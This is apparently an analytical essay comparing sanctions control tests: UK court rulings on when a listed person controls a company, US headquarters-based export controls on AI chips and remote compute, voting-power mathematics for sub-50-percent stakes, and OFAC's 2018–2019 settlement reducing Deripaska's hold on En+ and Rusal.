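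Flaux thought that Putin, Nabiullina or both controlled the bank. The High Court judge had reached the opposite conclusion by excluding control that comes from political office. Flaux found no such exception in the regulation, which covers control "by whatever means", and adopted counsel's phrase that the test applies to a person who "calls the shots". He accepted that Putin might therefore control every company in Russia. He thought this absurd result came from the government's decision to list the head of a command economy without thinking through the consequences, and that changing the regulation's wording was up to ministers and Parliament.

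This opinion rested on less evidence than its tone suggests. The banks had conceded that if political office counted, Putin or Nabiullina could influence National Bank Trust in significant respects. The judges therefore had to interpret the regulation but did not have to decide whether either official had ever directed the bank.

Ten days later OFSI announced that the government did not presume a listed official controlled a private company merely because the company was based in that official's country. The UK government also said that when it listed an official who controlled a public body, it would try to list the body too. In November 2023 it issued guidance that being president does not by itself give Putin control of every Russian company, but Parliament did not change the regulation's wording.

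According to Swissinfo, the Mints family asked the UK Supreme Court to hear a further appeal, and their lawyers later said in court filings that the court had agreed. In practitioners' accounts, no Supreme Court ruling has displaced Flaux's reading. *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures* (June 2026), by the London barrister Victor Steinmetz, still cites the Court of Appeal as the authority on regulation 7.

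### Litasco and control that already exists

Two days before the November 2023 guidance, Foxton took a much narrower view in his judgment in *Litasco*. Litasco, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, had sold 950,000 barrels of Nigerian crude to Der Mond, an oil trader in Senegal. Der Mond paid only part of the price. By March 2022 it owed more than €44 million, and it missed further payments after Litasco agreed to a new schedule. When Litasco sued, Der Mond argued that sanctions prevented it from paying because a listed person controlled Litasco.

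Der Mond first suggested Vagit Alekperov, Lukoil's founder and former chief executive, as the person in control. The UK had sanctioned him in April 2022, the same month he left Litasco's board. According to the evidence, he owned 8.5 percent of Lukoil, and nothing showed that he still directed the company. Foxton called the argument "pure speculation".

The other person who might have controlled Litasco was Putin. Foxton was willing to assume that Putin could take over the company if he decided to, but held that this was not enough. He wrote that the regulation was better read as requiring "an existing influence" over the company, not merely the ability to gain one. Otherwise Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of and whose managers never thought about him.

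Foxton also tied control to the particular prohibition. Der Mond said that paying Litasco would indirectly make funds available to Putin, so Foxton asked whether Putin could decide how Litasco used the money. He found no evidence that Putin could, and thought it "wholly improbable". He distinguished *Mints* because National Bank Trust belonged to a state body and the bank's lawyers had made the concession about control, whereas Lukoil was not state-owned.

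In both cases, the party arguing for a wide definition of control was the one being asked to pay. Neither the Mints family nor Der Mond had any interest in tightening sanctions on Russia. A vague test gives anyone who owes a Russian company money an argument for delay, and a court can take years to resolve that argument.

### Hellard and the kinds of control

The trustees in the High Court's *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024) had no such motive. They were managing the bankruptcy of Anatoly Motylev, a Russian living in London who had once controlled four Russian banks. The banks had collapsed, and their claims made up about 53 percent of the £741 million claimed by his creditors. They also held four of the five seats on the creditors' committee.

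The trustees did not know whether Putin or Nabiullina controlled the banks. They risked criminal and civil penalties if they let the banks vote and sanctions applied, but could be sued by the banks for shutting them out if sanctions did not apply. They asked OFSI, which sent its published guidance but declined to give an opinion, citing limited resources. OFSI also asked the trustees to drop it from the case and did not attend the hearing.

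Deputy Judge Nicholas Thompsell sorted control into four kinds, which HM Treasury's 2026 paper summarises:

- a legal right to direct the company, for example under its constitution
- directing the company in practice without a legal right
- a legal means of obtaining ownership or control later
- an ability to direct the company on request, which there is good reason to believe in although there is no sign of its present use

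(HM Treasury calls the third kind "de facto" and the fourth "de jure", which looks like the wrong way round.)

The court concluded that the trustees would not breach sanctions by letting the banks take part. Hill Dickinson's *Further clarification on meaning of ownership or control by a designated person* (2024) reads the judgment as requiring that control be "current and demonstrable" and that the trustees check again before paying out any money. HM Treasury, by contrast, maintains that a listed person can control a company without ever having used that power.

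These positions are compatible if "current" means that the power exists now, whether or not anyone uses it. The founder with the deed has such a power today, even if he never sends the notice. Putin's ability to seize a private company does not qualify, because he would first have to take control that he does not yet have. This reading fits *Litasco* and keeps the test workable. It is hardest to apply to the founder who relies on loyalty, because no document shows whether his associates would obey him.

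A later High Court case, *Edward Thomas & Ors v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2025), concerned the same bank that Flaux had discussed in *Mints*. The trustees of two bankrupt Russians wanted to distribute money to their creditors, and the bank was owed 99.5 percent of the debts by value. They feared that Flaux's remarks meant this would be a crime. Judge Parfitt allowed them to pay the bank's share to its London solicitors. The judge noted that Flaux's finding rested on a concession the bank no longer made, and that OFSI had told the solicitors it did not regard the bank as sanctioned.

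Between the hearing and the judgment, OFAC put National Bank Trust on its own list. An American firm could then settle the question by searching that list for the bank's name. British trustees had needed to apply to a court. They first applied in May 2023, and the judge agreed to grant the application in October 2024.

### Whether a company can know it is breaking the law

British criminal law partly protects a firm that makes an honest mistake about control, because the main offences require that the firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was dealing with a listed person's assets. Civil fines have no such requirement, and OFSI can impose up to £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater. Thompsell remarked in *Hellard* that it might seem "somewhat unfair (if not Kafkaesque)" to heavily fine someone who had committed no offence.

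HM Treasury suspects that strict liability has led more firms to turn away customers when it is unclear who controls them, which harms companies that sanctions were never meant to reach. It also warns that a firm may misunderstand the test and fail to freeze the assets of a company that a listed person controls.

OFSI's *Ownership and control* summarises the 42 responses to its 2026 call for evidence. Respondents encountered hypothetical control most often under the Russia sanctions, in cases involving state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Their costs rose when they had little information and had to hire lawyers or pass the decision to senior managers. The responses come from firms that would benefit from a narrower test, but OFSI's own conduct in *Hellard* supports them. It would not say who controlled the banks in that case, and a bank clerk with fewer documents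 is unlikely to be confident of the answer.

Defenders of control tests reply that governments can reduce the doubt without giving up the test. Since November 2023, guidance has meant that a British bank does not have to treat every Russian company as controlled by Putin, though the courts could still disagree. OFSI also lists checks that may reduce a firm's fine if it gets the answer wrong, such as researching the owners, contacting the company directly and repeating the checks over time. But a firm can do all of these and still not know whether it may make the payment.

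Guidance helps much more with doubts about the law, such as whether a president's office counts as control, than with doubts about the facts, such as whether three shareholders take instructions from a former owner. The control test exists mainly for cases where the facts are in doubt.

A presumption can put the burden of proof on the party that knows more about the facts. In *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 v Société Générale* (2025), Mr Justice Bright, applying EU sanctions law in an English court, concluded that once a listed person owns or controls a company, that control is presumed to extend to all the company's assets, including those of its subsidiaries. Anyone who disputes this must show that the listed person will not use or benefit from the funds. Steinmetz explains that a company might do this with a "firewall", which removes the listed person from daily operations and cuts off their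 access to the money. The European Commission has published guidance on firewalls.

The presumption spares a bank from tracing control through every subsidiary, because the company has to produce the evidence. But it applies only after someone has established that a listed person owns or controls the company at the top. Steinmetz adds that British courts have not yet decided whether the presumption applies under UK sanctions, where the words "owned or controlled" suggest that ownership alone is enough.

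It could also weaken another protection. A British firm that withholds a payment is safe from a civil claim if it reasonably believes that sanctions require it to. Steinmetz warns that this belief may be difficult to defend if the customer has a convincing firewall and the presumption can be rebutted. Thompsell had found a similar gap in *Hellard*. The protection requires a belief, so it does not help trustees who cannot decide whether sanctions apply and withhold payment only to be safe.

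Licences are the remaining safeguard. According to Steinmetz, the Supreme Court has held that the UK regime is deliberately broad and relies on licences to correct unintended results. This puts a heavy burden on the licensing system, because OFSI can license a payment only on grounds set out in the regulations, and applications can take a long time.

A licence application can, however, get an answer from OFSI about control. National Bank Trust applied for a licence as a precaution when it was suing in the British Virgin Islands, and OFSI replied in July 2024 that the bank did not need one. In December 2023 OFSI had answered a similar question from the bank's solicitors the same day. OFSI had evidently formed a view about the bank and was willing to share it, which makes its silence in *Hellard* harder to defend.

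CFIUS shows how a broad control test can work when an official decides in advance. The parties to an investment can submit it for review before they complete it, disclose their contracts and obtain clearance, so they do not have to guess the answer and risk a fine later. Sanctions authorities could not review every customer of every bank, but they could review disputed cases involving large sums and publish the results so that other firms need not repeat the work.

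The British government promised more clarity on ownership and control in May 2025. Its call for evidence the following February included no options for changing the control test, and in June 2026 OFSI described the policy as still under review. The government is also considering changing the ownership threshold to "50% or more" and adding together the stakes of listed owners, as the EU and the United States do. Firms could then settle more cases from shareholdings alone. Under the present British rule, a firm checking a bank like SMP, in which two listed brothers hold about 38 percent each, has to find out whether the brothers act together. If their stakes were added together, the share register would be enough to show that the bank met the threshold.

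## The case for asking where the ultimate parent is based

A bank applying the British control test may have to find out whether three shareholders take instructions from a former owner. US controls on AI chips mostly avoid such inquiries by relying on location. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is the most important member of the group.

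The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence to receive the chips even if neither company is on any list. It would need one even if American pension funds owned most of the Beijing company's shares.

### From the 2023 rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Those restrictions depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could still install them in its own data centre in another country. BIS closed that route with the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to prevent companies based in China and similar countries from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models.

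The test applied even to deliveries to close US allies. It also applied to chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that US companies design. For these foreign-made chips, the rule covered a transaction if a company based in China or another D:5 country was the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user. A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by having a Malaysian distributor place the order.

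In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence worldwide for advanced chips and used the location of a company's headquarters to decide who could receive them more easily. According to JD Supra, data-centre companies based in a listed group of countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build in most of the world. Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and Country Group D:5, could apply only for a "national" one.

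The Diffusion Rule also moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 of the export regulations to § 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide licence requirement. The move caused problems four months later, although it had seemed purely administrative.

### The doubt of 2025 and the guidance of May 2026

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The headquarters requirement predated that rule, but for the most powerful chips it now appeared only in a provision that came from the Diffusion Rule. If BIS was not enforcing that provision, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could arguably buy those chips without a licence.

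Some companies apparently acted on this reading. Chinese technology companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan that obtained AI chips from US suppliers or regional distributors, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", which began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026, alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies with unrestricted access to the best AI chips.

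BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) calls a rare weekend release. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the headquarters requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. The agency's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's licence requirements covered only sales to companies based elsewhere. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice".

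Baker McKenzie attributes the guidance to questions from industry. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. If the gap existed, it lasted about a year. Under BIS's reading, there was no gap, and anyone who sold such chips without a licence during that year broke the rules.

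The confusion came from where BIS had put the test in its regulations, and a different test in the same place would have caused the same problem. But exporters had to infer from an enforcement announcement whether a central restriction on Chinese companies still existed, so they lost much of the certainty that a simple test should provide.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

The 2023 rule restricted Chinese companies' purchases of chips abroad, but they could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a customer in Shanghai rents a computer in Tokyo, the customer sends in data and a program and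 gets the results back, while the chip stays in Tokyo. Nothing has been exported as long as the customer receives no controlled software or technical knowledge.

BIS knew about the problem when it wrote the 2023 rule. In the same document, it asked cloud providers how they would identify customers developing large AI models and whether they could comply with further regulation. In January 2024 it proposed a rule on verifying cloud customers, which it has not finalized.

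The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Treasury also administers the 50 percent rule, which uses a quite different test.

The rule adds a new section, § 744.24, which attaches the licence requirement to the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company covered by the headquarters test. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not prohibit such services outright.

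The export regulations define knowledge of a fact to include awareness of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. So a chip seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. But if a customer deceives a seller that checked carefully, the seller has a defence that a bank lacks under OFAC's strict liability.

The rule covers both direct and indirect access, which matters because cloud companies often resell capacity. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 2,000 chips to a Japanese cloud company, which rents half of them to an AI developer in Beijing. The data centre has no contract with the developer, but it indirectly provides the computing power.

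An operator also cannot wait until the chips have arrived and then take on Chinese customers. Export regulations treat a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. If the Japanese data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and two years later wants to serve the Beijing developer instead, it needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including someone who took no part in the original sale.

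Companies also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made servers. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of controlled American parts, but a seller cannot use this exemption if it knows the server is for a use that § 744.24 restricts.

### The threshold in chips

A data centre provides "significant" computing power when it gives access to more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing capacity in US chip rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

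Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, without the speedup from skipping zeros, which the measure excludes. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758 chips. The same calculation with Nvidia's specifications for an older and a newer chip gives the following numbers.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
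|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,404 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 333 |

Leading AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold also covers much smaller projects. It is higher than one in the Diffusion Rule, which, according to JD Supra, required advance notice to BIS for certain shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

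A customer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its order between sites. The rule partly prevents this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provides a Chinese company with 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

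Training a single large model is harder across two unlinked sites, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for many users is much less affected, since each site can keep its own copy and answer requests independently. The linking rule therefore protects better against a large training project than against a large service spread over many small sites.

TPP also measures speed rather than total work. A customer that uses 700 H100s around the clock for a year gets more than 6 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold. One that uses 800 for a single afternoon exceeds it, though it gets only about 4,000 chip-hours. If BIS counts only the capacity a customer can access, the threshold will sometimes restrict customers that use less compute and not those that use more.

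Operators must also know whose use to add together. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each customer. Morrison Foerster, however, refers to "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves them from the rest. If the total combines all these companies' use, an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers using 400 H100s each would need a licence, though neither customer would exceed the threshold alone.

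### Existing customers and the recommender exception

Many data centres already had Chinese customers when the rule was published. Data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in the restricted category have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

This threat is strongest against an operator that plans to keep buying American chips, because one that already has all it needs would lose less if BIS refused future supplies. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of older data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access are "contestable". Until November, BIS's published position was that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, so these operators can argue that they relied on that position.

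The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. An operator could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese shopping company without a licence if the company used them to recommend clothes, but would need one if the company used them to train a general-purpose AI model.

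The exception makes the rule easier on ordinary commerce but is harder to enforce than the headquarters test. A company's headquarters usually stays in one place for years, while a customer can change the program it runs on a rented chip within minutes. Unless the operator monitors its customers' work, it may have to rely on their descriptions of it.

### Chips for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk that chips sent to an approved buyer in these countries will end up with someone else unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the office of the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on governments that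 tolerate evasion.

A company is exempt from this country requirement if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one to do the same. The rules use headquarters location both to exempt American companies from this requirement and to place companies headquartered in China under a separate restriction.

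The American company does not get a general exemption. If its Malaysian data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer, § 744.24 still requires a licence, because that section applies to data centres wherever they are and whoever owns them.

This arrangement is based on the assumption that an American parent will prevent diversion better than a Malaysian or Brazilian one. That may often be true, since US authorities can more easily inspect an American parent's records and punish its managers. But the arrangement also gives foreign data-centre groups a reason to acquire an American head office, so the definition of "headquartered" matters both for the companies the rule favours and for those it restricts.

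### What the test does better than a percentage

A government can apply the headquarters test without identifying a dangerous company by name. If a Chinese AI developer registers a new subsidiary in Singapore, the test covers it immediately. Under an Entity List entry that covers only the named company, BIS would have to find and list each new subsidiary. The test also covers subsidiaries whose names don't reveal their parent. One example is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba unit in Singapore that appears in the computing contracts of a company called Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

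The test is especially useful for large companies with widely dispersed shares, where a cloud provider following BIS's 2024 proposal might have found no owner to name. The headquarters of a large listed company are usually easy to find, and the provider needs to know only which company is at the top and where it is based, not who owns it.

Selling shares to foreigners does not help a company escape this test either. Suppose American funds buy 60 percent of a Beijing AI developer, each taking a small stake. Chinese shareholders now hold a minority, so a test based on their combined stake might no longer cover the developer. But its headquarters are still in Beijing, and the Chinese government has as much power over its offices and staff as before. If the concern is that a government can demand a company's AI models or direct its research, the company's location is better evidence of that risk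 than its shareholders' nationality.

This reasoning would not work for most financial sanctions. OFAC listed the Rotenberg brothers to deprive two particular men of their assets, and where a company has its head office is weak evidence of whether they own it. Chip controls are meant to limit what whole countries can do with AI, so a test based on location suits them much better.

### Minority stakes, joint ventures and moved offices

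The test's reach depends on what "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean. In 2023 BIS invited comments on how to define companies that met the test and on whether exporters could get the information to apply it. The May 2026 guidance used both terms again without defining either. A company's headquarters could be where it is registered, where its senior managers work, or where it does most of its business.

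The definition of "parent" determines whether the test covers the Singapore start-up that is 49 percent owned by a Chinese company. If a parent must hold a majority of the shares or votes, the start-up has no parent and counts as a Singapore company. If the power to direct the business is enough, the Chinese shareholder may well be its parent, especially if the other 51 percent is split among many small investors who rarely vote.

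Joint ventures are even more awkward. If a Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a data-centre business, neither has a majority. OFAC's 50 percent rule would block the business if either owner were blocked, but under a majority definition of "parent" it would have no parent, so only the location of its own headquarters would count. Under a control definition, an exporter would need the owners' agreement to find out who appoints the managers and what happens when the owners disagree.

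A company with no corporate parent can also fall outside the test even if it has a single Chinese owner. Suppose a businessman in Shanghai personally owns all the shares in a Singapore company whose offices and managers are in Singapore. In the ordinary sense of the words, he is not a "parent company" and has no headquarters. OFAC's ownership rule would cover the company if he were a blocked person. The headquarters test would cover it only if BIS treated the place from which he directs the company as its headquarters, or treated an individual owner as a parent.

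The November rule partly addresses these cases through checks on customers. BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or Country Group D:5. An operator would therefore have to look for the businessman in Shanghai and the 49 percent shareholder. But this duty is wider than the licence requirement, which still depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

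An operator that finds such an owner could accept the customer, apply for a licence as a precaution or refuse the business. Its future chip supplies may depend on this choice, so it has a strong reason to refuse, much as banks turn away companies whose control is unclear. The simple geographical test then becomes an inquiry into ownership and control, at least for companies with unusual structures.

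A founder can also try to leave the category by moving the head office. Moving a subsidiary from Beijing to Singapore achieves nothing if its parent stays in Beijing, but moving the company at the top may take every company below it out of the category too. If a company's headquarters is defined as the place where it is registered, the founder only needs to put a new Singapore holding company above the Chinese business. If it is defined as the place where senior managers are based, the founder has to move them as well, which is more expensive and easier for an investigator to verify.

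Even a real move may leave most of the engineers, customers and revenue in China. A test based on the main place of business would still cover such a company, but would be harder to apply to a company that develops its models in China, sells them in Europe and has its managers in Singapore. The founder might gain more by moving the head office to the United States. If BIS accepted the move, the company would leave the restricted category and qualify for the American exemption from the five-country licence requirement.

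### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

The headquarters test treats every company based in a D:5 country the same way. A provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai hospital group that analyses medical scans, just as it would to rent them to a military contractor. A Paris company that trains a model for the Chinese military is outside the test, though other export controls may apply to it. With the recommender exception, BIS partly admits that use matters as well as nationality.

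Country Group D:5 is also a crude list for this purpose, because officials did not design it for AI. BIS takes it from the State Department's list of countries under US arms embargoes, and the State Department's version prevails if the two differ. In late 2023 the group formally listed 23 countries, including Cyprus. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) explains that Cyprus was in effect no longer a member, because the State Department had suspended its status for a year. The treatment of a Cypriot company seeking AI chips therefore depended on a decision about arms sales.

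Case-by-case licensing makes these errors less harmful than mistakes under OFAC's rule, which blocks companies automatically. BIS can approve the hospital's project and refuse the contractor's. The benefit depends on BIS deciding quickly, because a customer waiting months for computing power may rent it from a provider that uses Chinese chips.

The US chip industry objects more generally to losing customers. In comments on the 2023 rule, the industry's trade association, SIA (2024), argued that restrictions reduce the revenue that pays for research, and put China's share of US chip sales in 2022 at 35 percent. It urged the government to compensate by opening up markets in third countries. A headquarters test works against that aim by restricting sales to Chinese-owned businesses in those same countries. SIA's members profit from the sales, but the losses are real and also affect the countries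 that host the data centres. In Malaysia, the rule could hurt projects that depend on Chinese demand, in an industry already facing doubts about its financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

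## How much control survives when a stake falls below 50 percent

The tests differ most in how they treat an owner who holds slightly less than half of a company. OFAC's automatic rule usually does not cover such a stake, the British control test may, and BIS has not yet said whether the holder counts as a parent under the headquarters test. The right treatment depends on how much power an owner loses by dropping below half, which can be calculated for votes at a shareholders' meeting.

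### Voting power among small shareholders

The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures how often a voter decides the result. If shareholders join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, the shareholder whose votes take the total past half is pivotal. A shareholder's power is the probability of being pivotal. Shapley and Shubik had companies in mind as well as parliaments, as Crama and Leruth (2011) note in a survey of the field.

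Suppose one shareholder holds a share w of the votes, less than half, and a huge number of tiny shareholders hold the rest. Milnor and Shapley's *Values of Large Games II* (1978) calls such a crowd an "ocean", because it has no order or cohesion. In a random order, the amount of the ocean that comes before the large holder, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − w. The large holder is pivotal if the votes before him do not exceed half but do so once he adds his own:

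x ≤ 1/2 and x + w > 1/2, which means 1/2 − w < x ≤ 1/2.

This interval has length w and lies within the range from 0 to 1 − w, so the probability that x falls in it is w/(1 − w).

| Stake | Voting power |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 35% | 0.54 |
| 45% | 0.82 |
| 49% | 0.96 |

The formula also gives the fraction of the other shares that must vote against a large shareholder to defeat him. A shareholder with 45 of 100 votes loses only if more than 45 of the other 55, or about 82 percent, are cast against him. Many small shareholders never vote, so he will usually win.

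When an owner cuts his stake from 51 percent to 49, his power therefore falls only from 1 to 0.96. If he then goes down to 25 percent, he loses nearly two thirds of his remaining power. This is the best mathematical argument for a threshold well below 50 percent.

But the figures apply only if nobody else has a large block. If one rival holds 51 percent, it wins every vote alone, and the 49 percent holder has no power over the outcome.

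Two equal blocks give a result in between. Suppose two unconnected investors hold 49 percent each and the ocean of small shareholders holds 2 percent. Either investor can win with the support of the other, or with more than half of the ocean. If all shareholders are placed in random order, the two investors fall on opposite sides of the ocean's midpoint half the time, and a small shareholder is then pivotal. The rest of the time, one of the two investors is pivotal, with equal chances. Each investor therefore has a power of only 0.25, despite holding 49 percent.

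The same stake can have a power of 0.96, 0.25 or zero, depending on who holds the other shares, but a fixed percentage threshold treats all three cases the same.

The Shapley–Shubik index leaves out alliances, contracts and board rights, and economists disagree about whether it is the right one for companies. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech applied it and the rival Banzhaf index to British shareholders, and the Banzhaf index performed better. The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter would decide the result if everyone else voted yes or no at random, with equal odds. Under that assumption, the votes of thousands of small shareholders split almost evenly, so even a 20 percent holder decides nearly every time. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore gives the more cautious estimate of the power a large holder keeps when the other shareholders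 are many and small.

### Deripaska's stake in En+

The most closely supervised reduction of a stake to below 50 percent began on 6 April 2018, when OFAC listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and En+, the energy and metals group in which he held about 70 percent. En+ owned 48 percent of Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. That stake was too small to block Rusal automatically, so OFAC listed Rusal by name as a company that En+ owned or controlled.

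The price of aluminium soared, and Rusal's subsidiaries in Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and elsewhere faced closure, according to the U.S. Treasury's (2018) letter to Congress explaining the eventual settlement. OFAC issued temporary licences to keep the business running and negotiated with the companies for eight months. Under the settlement, Deripaska's stake in En+ fell to 44.95 percent, and he is not allowed to increase it.

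The Swiss commodity trader Glencore exchanged its 8.75 percent of Rusal for new En+ shares equal to 10.55 percent of the enlarged company (En+ Group 2019). This dilution alone would have reduced a 70 percent stake to about 63 percent. The other 18 points of the decline came from shares that went to a charitable foundation and to the Russian state bank VTB, which took shares that Deripaska's companies had pledged for loans (En+ Group 2019).

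With 44.95 percent of the votes and only small shareholders against him, Deripaska would still have had a voting power of 0.82. OFAC evidently understood this, because it also limited his votes to 35 percent. He had to give the votes above that limit to a trust, which must vote with the majority of the other shareholders.

The effect is larger than you would expect from the change from 45 to 35. The table compares three arrangements, assuming for simplicity that all other shareholders are small and independent.

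| Arrangement | Proportion of the other shares he needs to win | His voting power |
|---|---|---|
| He votes all 44.95% | 9% | 0.82 |
| He votes 35% and nobody votes the rest | 18% | 0.64 |
| He votes 35% and the trust votes the rest with the majority of the others | 27% | 0.46 |

If the extra shares had lost their votes, Deripaska's 35 percent would have been a larger part of the votes cast. OFAC instead made the trust vote with the other shareholders, which gave those votes to his potential opponents. But 35 percent is still enough to block any decision that needs two thirds or three quarters of the votes, as changes to a company's constitution often do.

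To keep shareholders from voting with Deripaska out of loyalty, OFAC also required those with family or professional ties to him to hand their votes to independent third parties. It required the same of VTB for the shares it took over. The trustees are a weak point because their independence depends on who picks them. When En+ named three people to the voting trust, it gave no details of how it had selected them, according to Engineering News' *Three named to En+ voting trust as Deripaska looks to reduce stakes*.

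OFAC also set rules for En+'s board, because the board runs the company. Deripaska may nominate no more than four of the twelve directors, and his nominees may not sit on the audit or nominations committees. The other eight must have no business, professional or family ties to him. A recruitment firm helps select them, and OFAC vetted the first group. Before the sanctions, only three directors were independent.

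Deripaska may not appoint any directors at Rusal, and eight of its fourteen directors must be independent. After the swap with Glencore, En+ holds 56.88 percent of Rusal, so blocking En+ would now automatically block Rusal. Deripaska's economic share of Rusal through En+ is about 26 percent (0.4495 × 0.5688).

The agreement also restricts payments to Deripaska. He received no cash for the shares he gave up, and any dividends on those he kept go into a blocked account. He and En+ signed a deed promising not to restore his influence through a contract, a trust or any other arrangement. En+ and Rusal must certify every month that they are complying, send OFAC their board minutes and report any change in the directors or trustees. The agreement lasts as long as Deripaska is on the sanctions list. OFAC removed the companies from the list on 27 January 2019.

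### Criticism of the En+ agreement

Many in Congress thought OFAC had conceded too much. A Senate resolution against the delisting received 57 votes, a majority but not enough to stop it, according to K&L Gates' *OFAC Announces Intent to Remove Sanctions on UC Rusal plc* (2019). Some House Democrats suspected that President Trump was helping an ally of Vladimir Putin. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told lawmakers that the White House had played no formal role in the decision, according to The New York Times' *Mnuchin Defends Plan to Lift Sanctions on Russian Oligarch’s Companies* (2019).

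The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* objected that Deripaska and people with current or recent family links to him would apparently keep a majority of the company's shares. According to KYC360's *Sanctions* (2019), his former wife and her father held 7.5 percent, which would bring the total to about 52 percent. OFAC's rule does not add the relatives' shares to his, because the relatives are not blocked. Treasury answered that independent third parties would vote the relatives' shares, which addresses control but leaves the family its claim on the profits.

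Critics also doubted that Deripaska had received nothing for his shares. Richard Nephew, a former State Department sanctions official, thought the agreement "mostly technically sound". But he argued in *U.S. Sanctions Relief* (Nephew 2019) that if VTB, a state bank, cancelled a large debt in return for the shares, the effect could be the same as paying him cash. Whether Deripaska gained depends on prices that nobody disclosed. He would have gained if VTB cancelled more debt than the shares were worth, but if the two were equal, he merely lost his collateral, as any defaulting borrower would.

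Eric Sohn of Dow Jones, who wrote the KYC360 article, worried that Deripaska could still borrow against his remaining shares or exchange them for shares in another company and sell those. A Treasury spokesman replied that anyone who acquired the shares, or accepted them as security for a loan to him, would risk sanctions. That risk is a much stronger deterrent for a Swiss bank than for a Russian lender already under sanctions.

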